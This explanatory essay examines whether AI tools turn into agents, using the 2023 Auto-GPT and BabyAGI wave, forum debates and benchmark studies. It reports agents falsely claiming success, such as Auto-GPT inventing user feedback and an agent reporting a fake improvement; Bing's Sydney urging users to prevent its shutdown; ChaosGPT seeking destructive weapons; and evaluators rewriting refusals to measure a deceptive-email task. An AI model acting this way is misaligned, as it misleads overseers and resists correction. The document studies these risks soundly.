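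In support, he quoted Gwern, who argued that people check a tool's answers less as they come to trust it, and that a clever tool may contain search processes that find dangerous intermediate steps. Gwern had considered the second worry mostly theoretical until he saw how well GPT-3, which had learned only by predicting text, could play the part of an agent.

This is a serious objection to Karnofsky's safety case, which depends on people being able to judge what the tool shows them. The 2023 programs also lend the objection some support. Auto-GPT is a tool or an agent depending on its approval setting, so the word "tool" describes how somebody is using the system more than the system itself.

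But the objection holds only if the planner is better than its user, and GPT-4 was not. With a weaker system, the person at the last step makes a large difference, like the parent who notices that the museum visit starts before the train arrives. Anyone can also observe whether a person decides before the action happens. The thesis is a prediction about that step, and it can be true or false even if the step matters little for safety once machines plan very well. RobertM wasn't sure how to evaluate the predictions, which is consistent with thinking that they concern the wrong thing.

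### The agent overhang

Zvi Mowshowitz, who blogs as thezvi, was already convinced that people would turn models into agents, and he considered the consequences. He did so briefly in *AI #6*, one of his regular surveys of AI news, and at greater length in his post about Auto-GPT.

His Plan A was to have AIs that aren't agents. He could see the attraction of asking a vastly superhuman but passive model how to make humans smarter, or how to build safe fusion plants, and getting its best answer without worrying that it would pursue the goal itself. He did not know whether such a model would stay passive, because a system that predicts human writing well must learn much about how people pursue goals. Even if it did, Plan A works only if nobody wraps code around the model to make it an agent. "We've checked with actual humans about the possibility of kindly not doing that," he wrote, and it had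 not gone well.

So he moved to Plan B, which is to build agents early, while the models are weak. He wanted to avoid an "agent overhang". In AI safety, an overhang is capability that nobody is using yet and that one change could release all at once. Suppose language models improve by one unit a year, from 1 to 5, and an agent is about as capable as the model inside it. If people turn each model into an agent as it appears, the world gets agents of strength 1, then 2, then 3, and can learn from their mishaps. If everyone holds back for four years and then somebody builds one, the first agent has strength 5.

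He therefore welcomed the hobbyists' work, though he thought it could end badly. In *AI #6* he wrote that if making an agent was this easy, he wanted whatever could go wrong to go wrong quickly, while the damage would still be fairly contained. He thought that if an agent could already threaten humanity in April 2023, the world was doomed anyway, short of a very early close call.

One weak point in the argument is its claim that people were asked not to build agents and refused. Writers had warned about agents for years, but nobody had made a rule against wrapping GPT-4, and OpenAI was selling access to it. The best-known appeal of that spring, an open letter calling for a six-month pause, was about developing AI models. The wave shows what people do when nothing prevents them, which is weaker evidence for thezvi's conclusion that there was clearly no way to stop them.

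A commenter on Seth Herd's *Agentized LLMs will change the alignment landscape*, an April 2023 LessWrong post, pointed out that an agent like AutoGPT does its thinking through calls to OpenAI's computers, so OpenAI could cut it off if it began to do something alarming. To survive, the agent would have to defeat OpenAI in particular. No company can cut off an agent that runs on an open-source model in this way, so by the time it did something alarming it might be too late. Plan B is therefore more attractive for models that a company hosts than for models that anyone can download.

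However, OpenAI was also connecting its model to outside services, and had announced its plugins before Auto-GPT or BabyAGI was on GitHub. This supports thezvi's pessimism better than anything the hobbyists did.

Plan B also works only if the early agents work at least a little. If GPT-4 lacked some skill that agents need, such as noticing that it was repeating itself, then wrapping it would use up little of the overhang, and a later model that had the skill could still go from useless to capable in one step. Thezvi expected the tinkering to at least show which problems lay in the model and which a better wrapper could fix.

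People also have to recognise a warning sign when they see one. Amjad Masad, the head of the software company Replit, had proposed that the ultimate test of such an agent was whether it could make money. Thezvi asked whether anyone would say in advance that a particular result would make them worry. One reader replied that an agent that noticed overlooked bargains would alarm him only slightly, but one that planted a false story in the *Wall Street Journal* and made 100 million dollars from the resulting market panic would alarm him a great deal. Most of what an agent might plausibly do falls between those two cases, and nobody in the discussion said at what point in that range they would start to worry.

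### Herd's argument from ease

Thezvi's case allows for agents being hard to build. He thought Auto-GPT's failure to hold on to its goals properly was "a key and perhaps fatal weakness", and that fixing it would take years of tinkering by the whole internet. He ruled out only that people would lose interest, since a working agent would be enormously profitable.

Seth Herd, who studies how language models compare with human cognition, was more impressed by how quickly people built the first versions. In *Agentized LLMs will change the alignment landscape*, he wrote that he had expected people to build self-prompting loops eventually, as an imitation of human thought, but hadn't expected GPT-4 to make useful multi-step planning so easy. He estimated that BabyAGI had taken about three days to build, with GPT-4 writing all the code, and inferred that improvements might also be easier than people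 would have guessed.

He expected large improvements because of an analogy with the brain. A person solving a hard problem breaks it into parts, keeps track of which part comes next, reflects on progress and remembers earlier attempts. GPT-4 does little of this when answering one message. The wrapper adds a rough version of each: the loop provides what psychologists call executive function, the vector store provides memory of particular events, and further prompts provide reflection. Other pieces also seemed to fit more easily than he had thought. In HuggingGPT, a chat model learned to use other software from about 40 examples, and he thought a technique called Reflexion could use the loops to make the model better at a variety of tasks.

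Herd called the existing programs limited and error-prone, and he labelled his claim a prediction about near-future progress. The prediction assumes that a program that was easy to start will be easy to improve, which isn't a safe inference. A first version is quick to write when it relies on abilities the model already has. The remaining faults are then likely to be ones the model cannot fix by itself, and three days spent on the loop give no estimate of how long those will take. The new development was GPT-4's ability to write a sensible-looking plan and choose a command without special training for the job. Tallinn had already called the loop trivial in 2011, when nobody had a model worth putting in it.

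Herd expected that anyone would be able to start an agent, that commercial agents would get cleverer with every new model, and that attack would be easier than defence. He thought this would ultimately require very strong global monitoring, including an end to private encryption. ChaosGPT was too stupid to get far, but it gave him his first visceral fear of AI because he could read its reasoning as it worked out how to kill him.

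### Goals in plain English

Herd's one hopeful claim also depended on people being able to read those thoughts. An agent made from a language model takes its goal as an English sentence and reasons in English, so people can see what it is doing and may find it easier to align, meaning to make it do what its users really want.

For years, researchers had pictured an agent that pursues a formula, and they saw the formula as the source of the difficulty. A LessWrong commenter on West's question recalled a standard example from a 2017 talk by Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, in which a machine has to fill a cauldron. If the machine simply maximises the probability that the cauldron is full, it may flood the room to be sure, or resist anyone who tries to switch it off. The commenter thought that, with a few small technical steps, one could put a language model in a robot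 and ask it to fill the cauldron, and it would do so with ordinary common sense and stop if told to. Another commenter explained that the model has learned from human text that people who say "fill the cauldron" want a full cauldron, not the highest attainable probability of one.

Readers of thezvi's post ran a small test of this. They described a man named Tom who tells an AI assistant to end cancer. The assistant kills all life on Earth so that nobody can get cancer again, and they asked whether it had satisfied Tom's request. One reader put the question to GPT-3 four times and counted two of the answers as technically yes. Another put it to ChatGPT running GPT-4, which said all four times that the assistant had met the request in some literal sense but that Tom could hardly have wanted this. Asked by the same reader to reduce each answer to yes or no, GPT-4 answered no all four times.

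Eight answers to one question, with no scoring rule fixed beforehand, are weak evidence. But the exchange raised a specific worry, that an agent's wrapper may contain a separate check that tests only whether a step serves the goal. The log could fill with warnings that the user surely didn't want the whole world turned into paperclips, while the check kept passing steps because paperclips were the goal the user had typed. The example was close to actual use. According to the same discussion, the most common trial task in Auto-GPT's voice chat was to make paperclips.

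One reader also objected that GPT-4 behaved well partly because OpenAI had put a great deal of effort into training it to, and that somebody with a leaked model could train the good behaviour away. Herd himself added that the agent may misinterpret its goal or lose it among its subgoals, and that its behaviour may drift if it keeps learning.

All of this optimism depends on people making agents by wrapping a model that has learned from human writing and changing it as little as possible. If developers instead get useful agents by rewarding them for results over long tasks, that training will also shape what the agent pursues, alongside the goal written in English. Another commenter said more bluntly that none of it would matter if somebody trained a system with one simple, desperate want and a superhuman ability to plan.

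### The wave in published warnings

Organisations and well-known scientists soon used the new agents as evidence too. In April the Center for AI Safety, a research and advocacy group in San Francisco, said in its newsletter that Auto-GPT and similar programs were "still in their infancy", planned badly and repeated their mistakes. But it counted them as a step towards dangerous autonomous AI because they reduce human oversight.

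The newsletter also described how ChaosGPT planned to find the most destructive weapons available, ran a few Google searches, settled on the Tsar Bomba, an old Soviet nuclear weapon, and tweeted about it. The newsletter used this to illustrate the "unilateralist's curse", in which many people can each take an action alone, so the least cautious of them decides what happens. If somebody builds an AI that can do severe harm, a single user's request could be enough to cause it.

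In June, Hendrycks, Mazeika and Woodside (2023) also used ChaosGPT as an example in the chapter on malicious use in *An Overview of Catastrophic AI Risks*. Their section on AI agents begins by distinguishing agents from tools, such as hammers and toasters, which people use for their own goals. They argued that developers increasingly build AIs as agents, and that somebody may give those agents dangerous goals. They called ChaosGPT "merely a warning" because it could not make successful long-term plans, hack computers, or survive and spread.

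A short calculation shows how far the example reaches. If n people each have a small, independent chance p of giving an agent a destructive goal, the chance that at least one does so is

1 − (1 − p)^n

If Auto-GPT had 50,000 users, about as many as later joined its Discord server, and each had a one in 10,000 chance of building something like ChaosGPT, the chance that at least one would do so was 99.3 per cent. The expected number was five. ChaosGPT was thus nearly certain to appear even if 9,999 users in 10,000 behaved sensibly. It is good evidence for Hendrycks and colleagues' worry about the worst user of a powerful system, but it shows almost nothing about what most people do with a useful tool, which is what the thesis depends on.

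The most prominent use came in the autumn, in a paper by 25 scientists and policy experts, including the computer scientists Yoshua Bengio and Geoffrey Hinton. It appeared on 24 October as *Managing AI Risks in an Era of Rapid Progress*, according to a notice from Berkeley's Center for Human-Compatible AI (2023), and in *Science* the following May. The paper, later titled *Managing extreme AI risks amid rapid progress* (Bengio, Hinton and colleagues, 2023), said that AI systems still had limited autonomy but that work was under way to change this. As an example, it said people had "quickly adapted" GPT-4, a non-autonomous model, to browse the web, design and carry out chemistry experiments, and use software tools, including other AI models.

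In the *Science* version, their references are OpenAI's plugins, the chemistry agent ChemCrow, HuggingGPT, and a survey from February 2023, which came out before GPT-4 and so can't be evidence about it. They do not include Auto-GPT or BabyAGI. This makes the example stronger, because a company's product and two research systems show that people with reputations to lose were also building agents, which one person with ChaosGPT does not show.

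Bengio and colleagues used the example only to show that the work had begun. They also expected something like Gwern's economic argument to hold. Once autonomous systems are faster and cheaper than human workers, companies, governments and militaries might have to cut back on expensive human checking or lose to rivals who do. They did not claim that the adapted versions of GPT-4 had already created this pressure.

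### How surprised a sceptic should have been

Whether the wave supports the thesis depends on how likely it was if the thesis is false. By Bayes' rule, the odds on a claim after some evidence are the odds before it, multiplied by

P(evidence if the claim is true) / P(evidence if the claim is false)

If a sceptic would have predicted the same thing, the ratio is one and nobody should change their mind.

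In 2011, Karnofsky thought people would wait until they were very confident that acting was safe. Suppose, for illustration, that a rush to build agents within weeks of GPT-4 had a 10 per cent chance if he was right and an 80 per cent chance if the attempt claim is true. A reader who began undecided, at 50 per cent, should then move to 89 per cent in favour of the attempt claim.

But a sceptic may have been talking only about dangerous systems, and even thezvi, who worried about AI more than most, thought Auto-GPT harmless. Hobbyists who typed in paperclips as a joke had no fear to overcome. If such a sceptic would have given the same rush a 70 per cent chance, the undecided reader moves only from 50 to 53 per cent. The wave is therefore strong evidence that people will make agents from tools they consider safe, but weak evidence about what they would do with a tool that frightened them.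 ChaosGPT did show that somebody would deliberately choose a frightening goal, though again with a model that could do little to achieve it.

Much of the evidence that people were trying to turn tools into agents also predated the wave. *List of Autonomous LLM Agent Projects* (Konwinski, 2023), a personal scratchpad last updated on 19 April, put Auto-GPT and BabyAGI beside ReAct from Google, Toolformer from Meta, and MERKL from AI21. Anyone who had followed that research already knew that serious labs were giving language models tools and letting them take actions. In April they learned that amateurs could do it too, and that a great many wanted to.

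People who deny the ease claim were not surprised by how quickly hobbyists built these agents. They say that useful agency is hard to add, but they accept that a loop takes only a weekend to write. A loop that reliably finished work would have surprised them, and in April thezvi found few reports of results beyond what GPT-4 or Microsoft's Bing chatbot could already do when someone prompted them by hand.

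The rush to try Auto-GPT is evidence of demand, since people liked the idea of handing over a goal and walking away. Demand helps agents displace tools, but it doesn't support the advantage claim, because it doesn't make agents any better. A reader who sided with Drexler, and expected narrow tools to win on economic grounds, had no reason to predict that hobbyists wouldn't try to turn GPT-4 into an agent. That reader would have been wrong only if people who had tried both a good tool and a good agent kept choosing the agent, and in April 2023 they did not yet have a good agent to choose.

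## What the 2023 agents could and could not do

Most people who described their own runs in April 2023 said the program took many steps but finished little. Over the following months, researchers tested similar agents on fixed sets of tasks and counted the successes. Their results were more mixed than the users' reports, and Auto-GPT did well on some tasks.

### Reports from users

Avram Piltch, who reviewed both programs for Tom's Hardware, a computing website, found no practical use that either handled well. In his most successful session, he asked Auto-GPT for a three-page website for a web design company he had made up. He wanted the privacy policy to say that the company collected no user data. He also listed stopping as a goal, because he wasn't sure the program would stop otherwise.

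After about 45 minutes and dozens of steps, Piltch had his three files. The home page advertised a team of experienced developers, though the company had no staff. The privacy policy listed personal information that the company might collect, including names, addresses and browsing behaviour, which was the opposite of what he had asked for. Piltch admitted that his instructions lacked detail. But a human designer would have asked him questions, and if ChatGPT had written a vague page he would have replied with a longer prompt, whereas Auto-GPT only prompted him to approve its next step.

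Piltch gave BabyAGI the goal of choosing and writing five tutorials on Windows 11. It listed five topics and wrote the first tutorial. Then it kept replacing the list and starting again at number one, sometimes with a topic it had covered two steps earlier. The tutorials were slightly better than Auto-GPT's, but BabyAGI never finished a list, and Piltch had to interrupt it.

On 23 April, Dan Corin, who had already tried Auto-GPT twice, published an account of a third attempt, including parts of the program's output. He ran the program four times, making the goal easier or giving it more help with each new run.

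1. He wanted help with investments. Auto-GPT searched Google for the state of the financial market, searched again for the best-performing stocks and funds, and downloaded an article from Forbes. Then it tried to download the same article over and over. Corin told it to look for mutual funds instead, which made no difference.
2. He restarted with the same goals, ready to step in sooner. The model wrote a sensible five-step plan, beginning with an analysis of the current portfolio, and then chose a command called "do_nothing". Corin asked for some stocks worth buying. The next reply contained the same plan, word for word, and the same command.
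3. He asked for a dinner-party menu and a grocery list. Auto-GPT found an article about recipes and searched it for appetisers that were easy to prepare and could be made in advance. The article didn't answer that exact question, and the run got no further.
4. He asked for one simple, healthy recipe, saved to a file. Auto-GPT opened a Food Network page of quick and healthy recipes, and the page-reading command returned a message that the text had no information on finding one. After several more visits to the same site, it recommended a Tuscan vegetable soup, with a link that didn't work. Google led Corin to a similar soup at another address on the site, so he couldn't tell whether the model had invented the link or the site had moved the page.

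Corin concluded that the agent could "do a lot of activities" but not accomplish much, and that he would keep using language models as a tool. He is only one user, and his choice is consistent with Gwern's thesis because the agent was considerably worse than the tool.

thezvi looked for results that other people had reported. His first answer to the question of what Auto-GPT had accomplished was "nothing", which he then called not quite fair. Some users found it good for market research, and faster than typing prompts into GPT-4 or Bing. Somebody claimed that it could hold complex conversations with customers, without showing that anyone was using it that way. Otherwise he noticed a striking lack of boasting, although he allowed that most people would rather use a program than write about it.

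These accounts aren't enough to estimate a success rate, because the writers chose their own goals and most described only a few runs. Many users, including thezvi, had access only to GPT-3.5, so the weaker model probably caused some of the failures.

### Five kinds of failure

The most visible failure was that the agents got stuck in loops. After a failed command, the model receives almost the same text as before, so it is likely to choose almost the same command again. thezvi thought this would be easy to fix. A few lines of code can detect that a command is identical to the last one, but the model still has to come up with a better one. When Corin noticed the loop and suggested another search, the program went back to the Forbes article.

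Distraction was harder to detect because each step looked reasonable. In Corin's third run, the goal was a menu, but the model narrowed it to a question about appetisers that could be made in advance, and it needed an answer before continuing. The article probably contained plenty of usable appetisers.

BabyAGI's tutorials are an example of forgotten work, because the program can easily drop a promised tutorial or write one twice. No ordinary code checks that the old tasks are still on the list after the model reorders it, and the execution prompt leaves out earlier results, as in the invented trip to Glasgow.

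A fourth failure, poor division of tasks, appeared in wrappers that let one copy of the model hand work to another. *Evaluating Language-Model Agents on Realistic Autonomous Tasks* (Kinniment, Sato and colleagues, 2023) describes a test of whether a GPT-4 agent could obtain a Harvard student's password with a deceptive email. The student had agreed to take part, and the researchers intercepted the messages. The agent delegated the background research to a second copy but did not mention that the target was at Harvard. The second copy researched a different person with the same name, and the first used the results to personalise the email. The error came from the handover, because the second copy had only the first copy's instructions to work from.

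False reports of success did the most damage, because they hid the other failures. While writing a Windows tutorial for Piltch, Auto-GPT proposed testing the draft on a group of users, and he approved the step. About ten seconds later it reported that it had refined the text based on their feedback, although it had no users to ask and had barely changed the text. In the website run, it proposed uploading the files to a server it had no login details for, and later wrote as if the transfer had succeeded.

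In *Benchmarking Large Language Models as AI Research Agents*, Huang, Vora and colleagues (2023) asked an agent to improve a program that classifies small photographs. The original program classified 51.80 per cent correctly and the agent's version 26.35 per cent, but the agent reported an improvement of 10 per cent, even though the original figure appeared a few lines above. The researchers' wrapper also required the model to fill in a "fact check" at every step, and there the model confirmed its false claim. Auto-GPT's criticism field, which the model also fills in, has the same weakness.

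Huang and colleagues also counted such errors. With Claude-1, an early Anthropic model, about 20 per cent of the runs on this task ended in invented knowledge or results, and about 40 per cent got stuck debugging the agent's own changes to the code. GPT-4 mostly avoided both problems but more often failed because of a bad plan, which it usually made in the first few steps and seldom repaired.

### Why small errors ruin long runs

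A model that usually gives good answers can still make a poor agent, because a long task offers many chances to go wrong. Suppose each step succeeds with probability p, the steps are independent, and nobody repairs an error. A task of n steps then succeeds with probability

p^n

| Success rate per step | 20 steps | 50 steps |
|---|---|---|
| 95 per cent | 36 per cent | 8 per cent |
| 99 per cent | 82 per cent | 61 per cent |

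A person who asks a chat model one question at a time would hardly notice whether it succeeds 95 or 99 per cent of the time. But an agent left alone for 50 steps would nearly always fail if each step succeeded 95 per cent of the time, and would succeed more often than not at 99 per cent. The chance of success falls below one half when a task takes more than 13 steps at 95 per cent, or more than 68 at 99 per cent.

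Now let the agent notice and repair a share r of its errors. The effective success rate per step becomes

p + (1 − p)r

With p at 95 per cent and r at 80 per cent, this is 0.95 + 0.05 × 0.8 = 0.99, so the agent moves from the first row of the table to the second although its first attempts are no better. If it caught every error and retried each failed step until it succeeded, it would finish every 50-step task instead of 8 per cent of them, and would need only about 53 attempts on average.

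This helps explain why the same model could be useful in a chat and hopeless in a loop. A chat user supplies most of r by correcting bad answers, and the 2023 wrappers had little that could do the same. Auto-GPT could pass on error messages, but inventing feedback from users didn't produce one.

The formula is a simplification and can be off in either direction. Some errors are harmless, while others, such as researching the wrong person, affect everything that follows. Second attempts aren't independent of first ones either. An agent that retries a failed download with the same command gains little from noticing the failure. Some actions, such as sending an email or buying the wrong thing, can't be undone.

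### Shopping and housework

*Auto-GPT for Online Decision Making* (Yang, Yue and He, June 2023) tested Auto-GPT in two simulated environments. It kept the same wrapper and changed the model inside it, so its main comparison is between models.

WebShop is a copy of an online shop with about 1.18 million products taken from Amazon. The agent receives an instruction, such as to buy a faux leather folding storage box of a given size below a given price. It can search, click, go back and buy. It succeeds only if the product, its attributes, the chosen options and the price all match the instruction. Yang and colleagues used only the first 50 instructions because running GPT-4 on more would have cost too much.

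ALFWorld is a text game set in a house, with goals such as heating a mug and putting it on the countertop. The agent has to find the mug and work out how to heat it. The evaluation used 134 games that the benchmark's designers had set aside for testing.

The comparison models were specialists, each built for one environment through imitation learning, in which a model learns to copy the choices in recorded demonstrations. They succeeded in 22.7 per cent of the shopping tasks and 30.6 per cent of the games. A rule that always bought the first search result succeeded in 6 per cent of the shopping tasks.

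Yang and colleagues also tried a change to the wrapper called Additional Opinions. Before each decision, the wrapper got a suggested action from the specialist model and added it to the prompt, with a note that the main model should use its own judgement. In the shop, they ran each model once alone and twice with suggestions, and averaged the two runs with suggestions. The table gives success rates in per cent.

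| Model inside Auto-GPT | WebShop, alone | WebShop, with one suggestion | ALFWorld, alone | ALFWorld, with one suggestion |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | 24.0 | 30.0 | 48.5 | 51.5 |
| Claude | 14.0 | 24.0 | 8.2 | 9.0 |
| GPT-3.5 | 12.0 | 20.0 | 7.5 | 3.0 |
| Vicuna | 0 | not tested | 0 | not tested |

Auto-GPT's best result in the study was in the household games. With GPT-4 it completed 65 of the 134 games, against 10 with GPT-3.5. It easily beat the specialist model, although it was allowed only 35 steps per game and the specialist was allowed 50. GPT-4 had no special training for the game. Yang and colleagues gave it the goal, a description of each action and one to three examples of how to use the actions. They noted that it performed poorly without the examples. The GPT-4 result is the best evidence from 2023 that a simple program built around an unchanged model could do a hard task.

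In the shopping test, GPT-4 made one more correct purchase in 50 than the specialist, a difference too small to mean much. But it was more careful. The specialist always bought something and was right 22.7 per cent of the time, while Auto-GPT with GPT-4 bought something in 68 per cent of cases and was right in 35 per cent of those. With real money, many shoppers would prefer the agent that sometimes buys nothing, though few would trust either to shop for them.

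The weaker models tended to finish without succeeding. In ALFWorld the Claude version finished 79 per cent of its games, but only about one in ten of those was correct. Vicuna, an open-source model, scored zero because it couldn't write replies in the format that the wrapper needed. The specialist model also got stuck in a loop. In one game it went to the same cabinet more than a dozen times in a row, so the problem isn't limited to language models or to Auto-GPT.

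The extra opinions helped most in the shop, where the specialist's advice was fairly good. With five suggestions at a time, GPT-4 reached 32 per cent, the highest score in the test, but this was only four more purchases than it managed alone. In the house the advice was often repetitive and misleading. GPT-4 rejected 85 per cent of it and did slightly better than before. GPT-3.5 rejected 77 per cent, but some of what it accepted misled it, and it went from completing ten games to four. When Yang and colleagues gave GPT-3.5 random suggestions in the shop, its success rate halved. So the advice was useful only to a model that could recognise bad advice, and the wrapper could not give a model that ability.

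"Auto-GPT for Online Decision Making: Benchmarks and Additional Opinions" concludes that Auto-GPT had potential for practical use, but acknowledges that two tasks can't represent the real world. Both test environments are also easier than the open internet because they offer a short list of possible actions and a goal that either has or hasn't been met. Neither would have allowed Auto-GPT to consult imaginary users.

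### Machine learning experiments

Huang and colleagues at Stanford compared wrappers as well as models. In each task of their benchmark, MLAgentBench, an agent has to build or improve a machine learning program. The agent can read and write files, run code and look at the output. On most tasks, a run counts as a success if the final result is more than 10 per cent better than the starting point.

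Huang and colleagues at Stanford built an agent that keeps a research plan and a log of past steps. They compared it with Auto-GPT and with a LangChain agent that uses the ReAct method, which alternates reasoning and action. In the first version of their paper, from 2023, both existing agents ran on Claude-1, with 25 attempts at each task. The Stanford agent did much better on five tasks. On the others, all the Claude-1 agents scored so close to zero that the researchers drew no firm conclusion.

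A later revision repeated the comparison with two newer models, OpenAI's GPT-4-turbo and Anthropic's Claude 3 Opus, which came out in 2024. Each combination of wrapper and model attempted each of 13 tasks eight times, for a total of 104 attempts.

| Wrapper | Successes with GPT-4-turbo | Successes with Claude 3 Opus |
|---|---|---|
| Stanford agent | 27 of 104 (26.0 per cent) | 39 of 104 (37.5 per cent) |
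| Auto-GPT | 3 of 104 (2.9 per cent) | 14 of 104 (13.5 per cent) |
| LangChain | 1 of 104 (1.0 per cent) | 35 of 104 (33.7 per cent) |

GPT-4-turbo succeeded nine times as often inside the Stanford agent as inside Auto-GPT. The plain LangChain agent succeeded once with GPT-4-turbo but 35 times with Claude 3 Opus, nearly as often as the Stanford agent did with that model. A wrapper's value evidently depends on which faults the model inside it has.

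The comparison probably favors the Stanford agent, because its designers built it for these tasks and adapted the other two to them directly. Even so, Auto-GPT came last with Opus and narrowly avoided last place with GPT-4-turbo. Its one excellent result was in an introductory data-science competition, where it succeeded in all eight attempts with Opus. The Stanford agent also succeeded in all eight, and LangChain's agent in six. Auto-GPT also succeeded in five of eight attempts at predicting house prices, another standard exercise for beginners.

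On the easier tasks, the Stanford agent often did better without its memory log. Huang and colleagues suspected that a long history distracted the model and led it to attempt bigger changes, which it then couldn't debug. They also found success rates of almost 90 per cent on a well-known older data set but between 0 and 30 per cent on competitions too recent to be in the model's training data, so testing only on familiar problems would have made the agent look much more capable.

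One estimate put the price of a run at a few dollars. The average cost of each success is that price divided by the success rate. If a run costs $3, each success costs about $12 at a success rate of 26 per cent and about $103 at 2.9 per cent. A user would also have to work out which runs had succeeded, because the agent's own report was not reliable.

### Questions that people find easy

The benchmark *GAIA* (Mialon, Fourrier and colleagues, 2023) came closest to a direct comparison between an agent and a tool. It has 466 questions that are simple but tedious for a person with a web browser. One is to find how many patients enrolled in a particular clinical trial, according to an official website. Each question has one short answer, so a program can mark it. Level 1 questions need at most about five steps and one tool, Level 2 questions need roughly five to ten steps and several tools, and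 Level 3 questions can need any number of either.

The researchers, one of whom worked at AutoGPT, kept the model mostly fixed and varied how people used it. They tested GPT-4 alone, inside Auto-GPT, and with plugins such as a web browser or a code runner. A person chose the plugins that seemed most useful for each question. Where the researchers could automate the test, they ran it three times and averaged the scores.

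People answered 92 per cent of the questions correctly, while GPT-4 with hand-picked plugins answered 15 per cent. It got no more than 30 per cent of the Level 1 questions right and none at Level 3. If a Level 1 question takes five steps and the model doesn't correct any errors, 30 per cent corresponds to a success rate of about 79 per cent per step. At that rate, only about 9 per cent of ten-step tasks would succeed.

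Auto-GPT did worse than the hand-operated version. Mialon and colleagues called its results disappointing at Level 2, and even at Level 1 when compared with GPT-4 alone, and also found it slow. They suspected its prompts and settings, and thought it needed a new test. *Eliza* (2025), a paper about a different agent framework, gives these scores in per cent:

| System | Level 1 | Level 2 | Level 3 |
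|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 alone | 9.68 | 1.89 | 0 |
| Auto-GPT with GPT-4 | 15.05 | 0.63 | 0 |

These second-hand figures agree with Mialon and colleagues about Level 2 but not about Level 1, where the figures put Auto-GPT ahead. If the figures are right, the loop helped on questions that needed few steps and hurt on longer ones, as the compounding formula predicts. The same source gives overall averages of 5 per cent for Auto-GPT and 4 per cent for GPT-4, a gap of only a few questions.

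Mialon and colleagues judged that a person working with GPT-4 and plugins offered the best score for the time spent. The person only chose the tools, whereas Auto-GPT had to choose them itself and either chose badly or used them badly afterwards. By this measure the agent of 2023 was considerably worse than a tool with a human operator, so Gwern's thesis gave nobody a reason to switch. The scores were soon outdated, as the best agent in *Holistic Agent Leaderboard* (2025) answered 64.8 per cent of GAIA's public validation questions.

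### Realistic tasks

Kinniment and colleagues worked at ARC Evals, a group that tests AI models for dangerous abilities and was later renamed METR. They wanted to know how close language-model agents were to surviving on their own by earning money, renting computers, copying themselves and adapting when a plan failed. They wrote 12 tasks that they considered easier than surviving this way. The simplest was finding a password in a computer's files. Others included setting up a Bitcoin wallet, making a phone call through an online service, and installing a language model on a rented server. The deceptive email to the student was among the hardest.

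"Evaluating Language-Model Agents on Realistic Autonomous Tasks" tested four agents built for the study rather than Auto-GPT. They were meant to perform about as well as the agents anyone could download. Two used GPT-4, one in a simple wrapper that let it run commands and the other in a wrapper that also let it browse the web and delegate work to further copies. The other two put an early version of GPT-4 and a version of Claude in the delegating wrapper. This allowed comparisons between wrappers and between models, but each agent attempted each task only once, for 48 runs in total, so the study could detect only large differences.

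All four agents solved only the easiest tasks and made some progress on a few of the harder ones. They often wrote plausible plans and carried out many of the steps, but consistently failed to get past difficulties along the way. In the formula, p was fairly high and r was low.

The agents failed even though they had some help. Human overseers checked risky actions and stepped in when the researchers' software went wrong. GPT-4 and Claude refused some of the tasks because their developers had trained them to decline unethical requests. To measure ability rather than willingness, the researchers replaced sentences such as "I cannot complete this task" with a promise to make a plan, and the model usually continued. In the email test they did this ten times in a run of more than a hundred actions.

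Kinniment and colleagues did not treat this as a limit on what GPT-4 could do. They warned that the same model might be more dangerous with better prompts, a better wrapper, or tools that made websites easier for it to use. They also expected that further training of the existing models could produce substantially more competent agents, even if the training had some other purpose, such as making the model a more helpful assistant.

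## The case that useful agency is hard to add, and the replies

The 2023 agents usually failed, and two explanations fit the failures. The wrappers may have been crude and the models slightly too weak, in which case ordinary progress would fix both. Or language models may lack something that agents need, which neither a better wrapper nor a bigger model would supply. Several writers argued for versions of the second explanation that year, but they differed on what was missing.

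### Capable but passive

JP Addison, replying in West's forum thread, thought both camps had been fairly wrong. On 9 April 2023 he wrote that single AI systems had become useful for many more things than Karnofsky's side would have predicted, yet were "extremely non-agentic". He would have expected a system to need agency to become so generally capable. Rereading Karnofsky's critique made him kinder to it, because Karnofsky had argued fairly narrowly that an advanced AI need not be an agent, and the AIs of 2023 weren't agents.

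Oliver Habryka, who runs LessWrong, disagreed. He argued that language models learn by predicting people, who are "pretty agentic". He also cited Sydney, a personality that Microsoft's Bing chatbot had shown earlier that year, which had tried to persuade many users to prevent its shutdown. Addison answered that the models were agentic compared with a rock, but fell well short of what he expected from an AI that could pass the LSAT, the entrance test for American law schools. He noted that ARC Evals had to "coax and prod" GPT-4 into steps that it should have taken if it had even rudimentary agency.

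Habryka was asking whether the models behaved like agents at all, while Addison was asking whether they acted as well as they answered. The ease claim depends on Addison's question, because a thin wrapper is enough only if the ability to answer carries over to acting. Addison did not deny the attempt claim, and he still roughly believed the arguments that AIs would become agents. He would have been wrong about the gap between answering and acting if a loop around GPT-4 had done a day's office work about as reliably as GPT-4 answered exam questions. On GAIA's questions, Auto-GPT did worse than a person choosing plugins for the same model, so the gap was real in 2023.

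GPT-4's skill at exams was also awkward for Gwern's argument that choosing actions makes a system smarter, since GPT-4 had acquired that skill with hardly any such choice. His claim was about eventual performance, so a clever tool in 2023 doesn't refute it. But few readers of his essay would have expected such a clever tool to come first.

A commenter made a sharper version of the same complaint on a LessWrong post in which Seth Herd argued that people should not think of artificial general intelligence as just another technology. The commenter had followed the debate since Karnofsky's critique and had almost accepted the thesis, but thought language models showed "a very surprising lack of agency" that, as far as they could tell, no AI safety theorist had predicted. They would have trusted the theorists' warnings more if the theorists' model of AI had made good predictions.

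Another commenter, arguing much as Gwern had in 2016, denied that there was a gap, because language models learn by imitating agents and can control robots usefully without extra training. As early as June 2020, a few weeks after OpenAI began offering GPT-3 through its API, somebody connected it to a command line and tried to make it autonomous. Models with live internet access followed, then startups such as Adept, then ChatGPT's plugins.

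Like the other experiments from before GPT-4, this history supports the attempt claim more than the ease claim. If connecting GPT-3 to a command line took a few weeks in 2020, people had almost three years to make such a loop useful before Auto-GPT appeared, yet thezvi found hardly anything that Auto-GPT had accomplished.

The sceptic then explained that by "agency" they meant a drive to change the world to one's liking. A language model shows no such drive. It uses a tool if somebody gives it one, but it only responds to a prompt and then stops. The thesis survives this objection because a wrapper doesn't need the model to want anything. Auto-GPT's user supplied the goal, and its code prompted the model again whenever it stopped.

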